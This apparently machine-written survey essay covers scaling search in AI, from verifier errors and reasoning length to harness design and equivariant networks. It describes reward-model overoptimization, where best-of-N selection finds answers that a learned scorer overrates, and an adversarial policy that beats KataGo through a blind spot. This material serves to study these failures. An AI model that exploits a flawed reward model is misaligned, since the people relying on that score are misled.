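Repeated attempts also solve real sets of problems more slowly than the formula suggests, because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a model that answers mathematics problems correctly 27 percent of the time on average. Ten attempts at each problem would solve 96 percent of them if all were equally hard, but they solve only 61 percent because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

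Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of still having no right answer to any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law. This happens because the easy problems are soon solved and the few very hard ones make up most of what remains. For instance, if the problems' success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. With more very hard problems, the same increase might only halve the number unsolved.

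Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a power law in the average requires a particular pattern of very hard problems. Its exponent depends on how many of these problems there are. A power law for repeated sampling therefore describes the test as much as the model, and a new set of problems can have a different power law.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A correct answer among many is useful only if the system can pick it out. Brown and colleagues found that when one model generated 10,000 answers per mathematics problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct answer (Pass@N) rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. When the system had to choose a single answer, by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

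The arithmetic is unforgiving even with a good verifier. Take the model with p = 0.1 again, and a verifier that accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is therefore right with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045) = 69 percent

No number of further samples changes that. Iyengar's formula gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N samples:

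(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that a sample is accepted, whether right or wrong. In the example, a = 0.1 and s = 0.145.

| Samples allowed | Perfect verifier | Verifier that accepts 5 percent of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 22 | 90% | 67% |
| 44 | 99% | 69% |

With few samples the two verifiers do almost equally well, so a small experiment would not reveal the problem. The ceiling is also much lower on hard problems, where people most need search. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, the first answer the same verifier accepts is right only 2 percent of the time. To raise that to 90 percent, the verifier could accept no more than about one in every 9,000 wrong answers.

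Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a ceiling on what repeated sampling can achieve. They let models submit programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked the passing programs with a much more thorough set. Passing programs from weaker models were more likely to contain errors that the ordinary tests had missed. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

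Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by a faulty program. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good. This is because answers accepted after many rejections come mostly from the hardest problems. For example, a model might solve each problem in one half of a set on 50 percent of attempts and never solve any in the other half. With the 5 percent verifier, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 87 percent of the time. If the verifier has already rejected ten answers, the problem is almost certainly one the model can't solve, and the next answer accepted is right about 1 percent of the time.

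Iyengar finds that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. On the same benchmark, the rate rose from 1.5 percent for a weak model to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can hold because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are subtle, so a larger share of them pass the tests. A test suite that works well for one model may therefore need replacing for a stronger one.

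Using more compute to check answers helps only if the checks fail independently. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one left accuracy on that set practically unchanged. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less.

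### Searching against a learned score

Many tasks have no tests, so developers rely on a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one people will prefer. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers works when N is small, but when N is large enough, the highest-scoring answer tends to be one that the reward model overrates.

To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked answers with the small models and graded the winners with the large one. The grade rose, peaked and fell, following the formula

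R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The first term in the brackets is the benefit of selection, and the second is the damage from the small model's errors. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with N, the decline is gradual. If the gain peaked at 100 samples, it would take about 5 million to cancel it. The team chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at 60,000.

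Ordinary random errors in the scores would make selection less effective without making the results worse, as Gao and colleagues show for simple kinds of noise. Something else must be causing the fall, perhaps that the small models make their largest errors on unusual answers. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, reached higher peaks.

How many comparisons a given amount of search needs is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derived an upper limit on the improvement from selection that grows roughly with

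√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K measures how far selection moves the system from its usual answers. When the system picks the best of N answers, K is about log N. Once K exceeds log M, more search doesn't improve performance without more data. More data also helps only a little. If every comparison is relevant to the question, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37 percent.

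The experiments covered that range of comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question, and the best achievable grade followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The judge was again a large model, not a person. Still, both studies suggest that on tasks without an exact test, prior learning limits how much search can improve performance.

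### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

A model can also search within a single answer by reasoning at length, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. o3's lead over GPT-4o depended partly on this, and longer answers raised the ceiling on performance in Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments. But a model that reasons for longer than it needs to can abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

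The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists five studies from 2025 in which accuracy rose with reasoning length, peaked and then fell. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the peak at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. Wrong answers also tend to be longer than right ones, but this is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, since hard questions cause both long reasoning and mistakes.

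According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), models lengthen their reasoning mostly by revising what they have already written. This could help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. Suppose each revision corrects a wrong answer 20 percent of the time and spoils a right one 5 percent of the time. With more revisions, accuracy approaches 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80 percent. It therefore rises on questions the model first gets right 40 percent of the time and falls on those it first gets right 90 percent of the time.

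Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested whether models reach a right answer and then lose it by reasoning further. They interrupted the models after each reasoning step and made them answer immediately. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percent on average, more than the models had gained from being trained to reason. Most of the models worked with both images and text, but the effect also appeared in text-only models.

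That figure overstates what a developer could gain, because nobody can stop at the first right answer without already knowing it. It also counts lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet models lost a right answer on 11 percent of those, compared with 24 percent of questions with free-form answers. Cutting the reasoning short removed much useless text, but the models still abandoned right answers about as often.

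All these results apply to the models as tested. Further training can move the turning point, for example by teaching a model to detect when it has finished, so a peak at 8,000 tokens is not a permanent limit on reasoning.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a verifier can reduce false acceptances to practically zero, which all but removes the ceiling in the table above. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

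Results from 2026 show how far this can go. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, and Lean's community certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports that an outside mathematician's checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version.

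An exact verifier makes search far more efficient if it can check a proof in parts. If a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 10^20 tries, which is far too many to run. If the checker confirms each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. This works only if the model has divided the proof into the right steps, and the checker can't identify those steps for it.

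Published accounts don't separate how much of such a result came from search and how much from better models. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so some of the result also came from a person. Anthropic could measure the share due to search by giving an older model the same checker and computation, or by giving the new model much less computation.

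### Is there an exponential wall?

The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of steps in a search. Complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, gives less reason than it once seemed to for thinking that this growth must eventually stop search from improving performance.

The standard example is 3-SAT, which gives n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, and asks whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps. Many results in computer science rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the exponent must grow in proportion to n for any algorithm. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation in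 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

The exponent can therefore grow more slowly than n. In a hypothetical case where it grew as the square root of n, a problem with 100 variables would need about 1,000 steps instead of 10^30. But a problem with 10,000 variables would still need 10^30. Such an algorithm would make larger problems solvable, though the work would still become impractical as n grew. No one knows whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose work grows only as a fixed power of n, which is the P versus NP question.

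For some problems, search has a proven limit. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary chess position, on boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis does not affect it.

The theorem limits chess programs less than it appears to, because it concerns ever larger boards and ordinary chess has only one size. It also applies only to programs that judge every position correctly, including bizarre ones no game would reach, but a program can win by choosing good moves in the positions that do come up. In Jones's measurements, perfect play took seven times more compute with each step in board size, yet on any one board the agents kept gaining about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute until they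 played perfectly.

Because the growth is exponential, each gain requires a multiple of the computation needed for the last. Better algorithms can lower that multiple, as alpha-beta pruning did for chess, and the 2026 result shows that even experts can be wrong about how far it can fall.

### Strong on average, weak at worst

An Elo rating measures how a player does against the opponents it has met, so a program can rate far above every human and still have a weakness that none of its opponents has found. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

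The attacker was poor at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur learned the method and won with it, without computer help during the games.

More search made KataGo harder to beat by exploiting positions its network misjudges, but didn't eliminate the weakness. The search relies on the network to evaluate the position at the end of each line of play. When the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search can correct the error only by reaching the capture of KataGo's stones. By the time the capture is close enough for the search to reach, it may be too late to save them.

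A follow-up project in 2024 tried to fix the fault by training KataGo against such attacks and by giving it a network of a different design, but new attackers beat every version.

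## Cases where removing human knowledge raised performance

Several well-known AI systems improved after their developers removed human knowledge from them, as Sutton would expect. Researchers have to compare the scaling curves of the versions with and without that knowledge to find out whether it was limiting the system's performance.

### Shift, exponent and floor

Suppose a method's error follows a power law with a floor:

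E(C) = F + A·C^(−a)

Structure can change any of the three constants. If it changes only A, it shifts the curve, and a shift that helps at one compute budget helps at every budget. For example, with F = 0 and a = 0.10, a structured method with half the general method's A has half its error at every budget. The general method always needs 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute to match it.

A method that starts with lower error can end up with higher error if its error falls more slowly as computation grows. Suppose that with computation C, the structured method's error is C^(−0.10) and the general method's is 2·C^(−0.15). The two are equal when C^0.05 = 2, which gives C = 2^20, or about one million. The structured method has lower error below that point, and the general method has lower error above it.

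| Compute | Structured method's error | General method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.710 |
| 1 million | 0.251 | 0.252 |
| 1 billion | 0.126 | 0.089 |
| 1 trillion | 0.063 | 0.032 |

After the crossing, the structured method keeps improving, but more slowly than the general one. If its structure imposes a minimum error, it levels off toward that minimum. For example, a structured method with error 0.10 + 0.5·C^(−0.15) has a lower error than a general method with error C^(−0.15) until the compute budget C reaches about 46,000, but its error stays above 0.10 at any budget.

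The claim that built-in human knowledge stalls progress requires evidence that it worsens the scaling exponent or adds a floor below which error can't fall. A comparison at one compute budget can't reveal either. If performance rises when developers remove some knowledge, that knowledge may have held the system back equally at every scale, or the developers may have improved something else at the same time.

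### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs began by imitating human experts. They also relied on hand-made descriptions of each position and on quick simulated games, called rollouts, to judge who was winning. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only through self-play. Two later programs used even less human knowledge.

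| Program | What DeepMind removed | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-made features, rollouts | Rules, search, convolution, self-play, board symmetries |
| AlphaZero | Board symmetries, most game-specific tuning | Rules, search, convolution, self-play |
| MuZero | Given rules for looking ahead | Search, convolution, self-play in board games |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised processors to AlphaGo Lee's 48. But DeepMind had improved the network as well as removing human knowledge. Zero used a newer type of convolutional network, and it used one network to choose moves and predict the winner, while AlphaGo Lee used two. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same games and found that each of these changes added roughly 600 Elo points. The final version of Zero was rated about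 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee, so the two network changes may explain most of the gap.

To isolate the effect of the human games, the team trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The two also had very different amounts of data, since AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in three days and the human collection was fixed. That difference is part of Sutton's argument, because self-play turns extra computation into extra data. The experiment shows that imitation alone was a poor way to use more computation, but not that human games are a bad place to start.

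Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether human knowledge did lasting harm. Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as Zero, but it started with human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. Zero's final version was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858 and won their match by 89 games to 11. This is the best evidence of such harm in the series. It would be stronger if both programs had trained for the same time at several budgets, since Zero's final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

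AlphaZero used one architecture for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without exploiting the symmetries of the Go board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change how good it is for a player, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training examples from one position. AlphaZero had to learn the symmetries from more games. Its opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40. The result shows that a program with enough computation can do without built-in knowledge of the symmetries, but not that this knowledge had held AlphaGo Zero back.

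*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game chess match against Stockfish and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed time for each move. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a longer match under fairer conditions, which AlphaZero also won. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so neither match compared them at equal compute.

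MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own model of how moves change a position and searched within that model. The game still enforced the rules during play and supplied the legal moves at the start of each search. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so removing the rules added little strength in board games. The main benefit was that the same method also learned 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator for its search.

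DeepMind never removed search. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055, more than 2,100 points below the full program.

### Stockfish replaces its evaluation but keeps its search

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that people had written and refined for years, with terms for pawn structure, king safety and other features. Its developers then added a small neural network called NNUE, whose design came from computer shogi. In 60,000 test games, the version with the network was about 90 Elo points stronger than the version without it.

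This comparison is unusually fair because both versions had the same thinking time, the same hardware and essentially the same search. The network took longer to evaluate each position, so the program searched fewer of them, but more accurate evaluations more than made up for that. The developers dropped the hand-written formula entirely in version 16.1, released in 2024.

Some of the human knowledge remained in the training data. The first networks learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching with the old formula. Later ones also learned from data produced by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. People also designed the network for chess. Its inputs describe where each piece stands in relation to a king, so most moves change only a few inputs, and the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again.

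Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, with many pruning rules that people wrote for chess. Since 2020 it has won most of the leading computer championships, usually ahead of Leela, whose design is more general. Hand-written evaluation had clearly become a handicap, but there is no comparable evidence against the hand-written parts of the search.

### Images without convolution

In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut each picture into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. This vision transformer uses no convolution beyond the division into patches, and it must learn from examples that neighbouring patches are related.

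The transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when trained on about 300 million. With the larger dataset, they needed between a quarter and half of the compute to reach the same accuracy. Networks that combined convolution with a transformer had a small lead when little compute was used, but it disappeared in larger models.

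The tuning behind this apparent crossing was not equal. Touvron and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet alone with stronger data augmentation, which shows the network altered copies of each picture. Their model reached 81.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.9 percent for a similar transformer in Google's study. Much of the apparent need for hundreds of millions of pictures therefore came from the training recipe.

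Convolutional networks also benefited from better training. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu and colleagues trained a standard network from 2015 with methods developed for transformers. This raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent without any change to its design. A series of design changes then raised it to about 82 percent, slightly above a leading transformer of similar size that used a similar amount of computation.

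Those were fairly small models. Smith and colleagues (2023) tested much larger budgets in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretraining convolutional networks on about 4 billion images for between 400 and 110,000 processor-core hours. Loss fell along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes over this range. After further training, the best network reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers with comparable compute budgets.

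That comparison roughly matched data and compute, and experts had tuned both kinds of network. It provides no evidence that convolution adds an error floor or worsens the scaling exponent. However, some ImageNet labels are wrong, so accuracy scores near 90 percent could hide a small difference. Brooks's warning about the resources needed to learn without convolution also held up poorly, since transformers turned out to be practical to train.

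### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, predicts this shape using a network with many specialised components. It compares the chain with related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to change together in evolution are often close together in the fold. It also stores information about every pair of positions, and "triangle updates" help keep this information consistent, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. Its final stage is equivariant to rotations, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way.

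AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, removed some of this built-in knowledge. It processes the related proteins much less, and it replaces the equivariant final stage with a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random places and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure. The developers trained it on randomly rotated examples so that it could learn the symmetry. They kept the pairwise information and the triangle updates.

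AlphaFold 3 was more accurate, especially where proteins meet other molecules, and could handle proteins, DNA and drug-like molecules in a single system. But its developers had changed the training data and the task along with the architecture, so the gain can't be attributed to the removal of equivariance. The simpler design also had drawbacks. On one test of drug-like molecules, 4.4 percent of predictions violated chirality, for instance by giving a molecule the mirror image of its true shape. The model also tended to predict compact structure in regions that are really disordered. The developers reduced this problem by training it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which show such regions as loose ribbons. This training data restored some of what the older system had learned using the built-in structure that the developers had since removed from the network.

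*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple, 2025) removed much more, using ordinary transformer blocks without related proteins, pairwise information, triangle updates or equivariance. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the predicted shape matches the real one on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14, a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |
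| SimpleFold, 360 million | 0.826 | 0.674 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |

ESMFold is the fairer comparison for SimpleFold, because both use a language model trained on protein sequences and neither uses related proteins. SimpleFold's largest version scored higher than ESMFold on the harder test and lower on the easier one. AlphaFold 2 scored well above both on the harder test, although it has fewer than 100 million parameters.

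SimpleFold improved slowly with size. Between 360 million and 3 billion parameters, its CASP14 score rose at a rate of about 0.05 per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, it would need to be about 300 times larger to match AlphaFold 2. That may be an underestimate, because the largest version also trained on about four times as many structures as the others.

The comparison is not a clean test of general methods either. More than 98 percent of the protein structures used to train the largest SimpleFold were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, whose networks have the specialised design that SimpleFold lacks. SimpleFold also used a frozen protein language model with another 3 billion parameters. The result shows that a plain transformer can learn much of what specialised models have learned, but not whether it could have learned as much from the roughly 160,000 experimental structures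 alone.

### The software around language models

A language model needs other software to act as an agent. This software, called a harness or scaffold, includes the instructions, the tools the model can call, and rules for what to keep when the record of its work grows too long. Some harnesses also prescribe a workflow, for example by having one copy of the model write a plan and another carry it out.

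Many programmers now apply the bitter lesson to harnesses. In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, Zmiev (2026) writes that "for every AI workflow we define, the next model makes it useless." He exempts small models that people run on their own machines and accepts that some customisation is still worthwhile.

An early controlled study gives him some support. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran published systems in which several copies of a model divide up a task. On a set of short programming problems, one such system had raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 52.2 to 68.2 percent, but it raised the accuracy of the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash only from 79.6 to 80.8 percent. The gain was bound to shrink somewhat, because a better model leaves fewer errors to correct. But the share of errors corrected also fell, from a third to 6 percent. The multi-agent systems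 still helped on a very difficult mathematics test.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that in business software, separating planning from execution helped weaker models modestly, but helped less as models improved.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of a harness matter by removing one at a time and keeping the rest fixed. It used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and one model from Mistral. The table gives the percentage of 500 real software problems that each model solved. In the last column, the model had to do everything through shell commands instead of using ready-made tools for reading and editing files.

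| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3, 30 billion parameters | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron 3, 120 billion | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron 3, 550 billion | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

Within the Nemotron family, the results follow Zmiev's rule. Planning and ready-made tools greatly helped the smallest model, while the largest did better with only a shell, at less than half the cost. Mistral's model is the exception. With the full harness it matched the largest Nemotron, but without the tools it lost 23 points. On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, it did slightly better without them. A model's training evidently matters as well as its capability.

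Managing the record of past work was different. When the models could take in only 32,000 tokens, shortening old material raised the largest Nemotron's success rate from 6.4 to 55.6 percent and the smallest's from 9.4 to 21.2 percent. The largest gained most because it worked for longer and so reached the limit. When it could take in 128,000 tokens, it gained only 6 percentage points. This part of the harness makes up for limited memory, so a more capable model with the same limit still needs it.

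### Complete harnesses compared

Developers usually choose a whole harness rather than its parts. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model one shell tool and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, with two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. They ran seven models and, unlike most earlier studies, repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

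On the larger of the two sets of software problems, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the harness altered the outcome on 13 percent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same setup, while changing the model altered it on 26 percent. SWE-bench, the project behind these problems, uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models.

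These results are strong evidence against elaborate harnesses for ordinary coding, but weaker evidence that newer models made them unnecessary. All seven models in the study were recent, and even the smallest did about as well with mini-SWE-agent as with Claude Code. Developers now train models specifically to work as agents, so some of the knowledge once written into harnesses has probably moved into that training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points when they switched to another harness.

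They also found large effects for particular pairings of harness and model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems. An elaborate harness can also lower performance more generally. On drug-research tasks in *TxBench-PP* (2026), a lean harness with three tools scored 4.4 points higher than Claude Code and 5.5 points higher than OpenAI's Codex with the same models.

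Differences are larger in broader office work. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst of seven harnesses for nine models, and 39.2 points for a Qwen model. Chance inflates such gaps. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of seven identical harnesses will differ by about 4 points on average. Chance is less likely to explain a result in *EverydayBench* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32 percent of tasks in Codex and 13 percent in Qwen Code. The gap was only 6.5 points with GPT-6 Sol, but Sol is also a stronger class of model, so its later release may not explain the smaller gap.

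*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against Zmiev's rule. Starace predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder research questions, the opposite happened among Anthropic's models. The choice of harness changed the score of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, by 28 points when he excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when he counted those runs as failures. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the others, which may explain part of its lower score. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and a model that can't reason at length before acting has more to gain from a harness that makes it plan.

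*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) found that specialised control still helps on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. An agent organised specifically for these games beat a general one, even when both used GPT-5.6 Sol. The two agents' computation wasn't matched, so some of the advantage may have come from working longer. But adding a small script to the general agent that restarts the game after a loss closed between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. The agent already had instructions on when to restart, so the script gave it no new information and only ensured that the restart happened.

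## Cases where built-in structure kept or widened its lead

Chess rules of thumb and agent workflows are approximations, so learned systems unsurprisingly came to do without them. But some knowledge about the physical world is exact, such as rotational symmetry. Researchers have measured scaling curves for networks with and without this symmetry built in, and in one large study, the networks with it widened their lead as compute grew.

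### Forces that turn with the molecule

Chemists simulate a material by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating. The standard way to calculate the forces, density functional theory, comes from quantum mechanics. Its computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so twice as many electrons take about eight times as long. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* that the computing time for a neural network trained on such calculations grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

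The forces obey an exact rule. If the force on a hydrogen atom points north and someone gives the whole molecule a quarter turn clockwise, the force keeps its strength and points east. For atoms at positions x and any rotation R,

force(Rx) = R·force(x)

The forces are therefore equivariant, while the molecule's energy, which doesn't change when the molecule turns, is invariant. Designers can build the rule into the network's layers, which guarantees that it holds whatever the weights are. They can instead train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the data, or add a penalty to the loss for predictions that break the rule, but neither method guarantees that the network will follow it.

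### Four networks and 34 million samples

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured what the guarantee is worth as training grows. They trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces from 34 million samples of neutral molecules, containing about 920 million atoms. Each model went through the data once. All four pass messages between neighbouring atoms, but they handle direction differently:

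- The unconstrained network reads the arrows between atoms as plain numbers, with no guarantee.
- EGNN keeps a set of arrows that turn with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances, angles and the twist among groups of four atoms, none of which change when the molecule turns.
- eSEN keeps more detailed directional patterns than arrows can express, and these also turn with the molecule.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted a power law to each network's lowest loss at every compute budget. The table gives the exponents and what the fitted curves imply.

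| Network | Exponent | Increase in compute to halve the loss | Loss at 10^16 operations | Loss at 10^17 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 132 times | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 55 times | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 15 times | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 5.6 times | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The unconstrained network would need about 490 times as much compute to match eSEN's loss at 10^16 operations. To match eSEN's loss at 10^17, it would need about 34,000 times as much, if its curve continues that far. The multiple would have stayed constant if eSEN had only a fixed head start.

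The same ranking appears when data or model size is the bottleneck. From the unconstrained network to eSEN, the exponent for data rises from 0.31 to 0.75, and the exponent for parameters from 0.28 to 0.82. These figures provide a check on the table. If a developer divides compute in the best way between parameters and data, with exponents α and β, the exponent for compute should be

αβ / (α + β)

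For eSEN this gives 0.39, close to the 0.403 fitted directly.

Counting operations can make equivariant networks look more efficient than they are, because they perform many small steps that leave processors partly idle. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also plotted loss against hours of training on identical processors, and the order of the curves by steepness stayed the same. Equivariant networks also kept their advantage on a more varied dataset that included metal complexes and biomolecules.

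Adding symmetry through the loss did not replace building it into the network. The researchers gave the unconstrained network a penalty computed from five random rotations of every sample. It learned slightly more from each additional sample, but its exponent for compute stayed the same. Processing each sample and its five rotations also takes six times as much compute, which by the researchers' fit leaves the loss about 29 percent higher at any given compute budget. Averaging the finished network's predictions over many rotations helped a little, then stopped helping.

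Another experiment used only 1 percent of the data, repeated 100 times during training. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted. Adding rotated copies of the data stopped the overfitting and restored the network's usual exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's curve remained steeper, so the gap kept growing.

### What made the curves steeper

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation by design, although Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe their networks as having increasing degrees of equivariance. Moving from the unconstrained network to EGNN, which adds this guarantee in its simplest form, raised the scaling exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. The larger gains came from representing the geometry in more detail. GemNet-OC, which uses no directional features in the technical sense, scaled better than EGNN, probably because its messages depend on four atoms at once instead of two. eSEN scaled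 better when it used the finer directional patterns its designers had included. The study is therefore good evidence that rich geometric structure, which includes symmetry, improves scaling.

Theory doesn't yet explain the size of the effect. Sharma and Kaplan argue that the exponent depends on the number of independent ways the data can vary. A molecule of 27 atoms, the average here, has 81 coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes only three of them. That should raise the exponent by about 4 percent, far less than the nearly threefold difference between the unconstrained network and eSEN.

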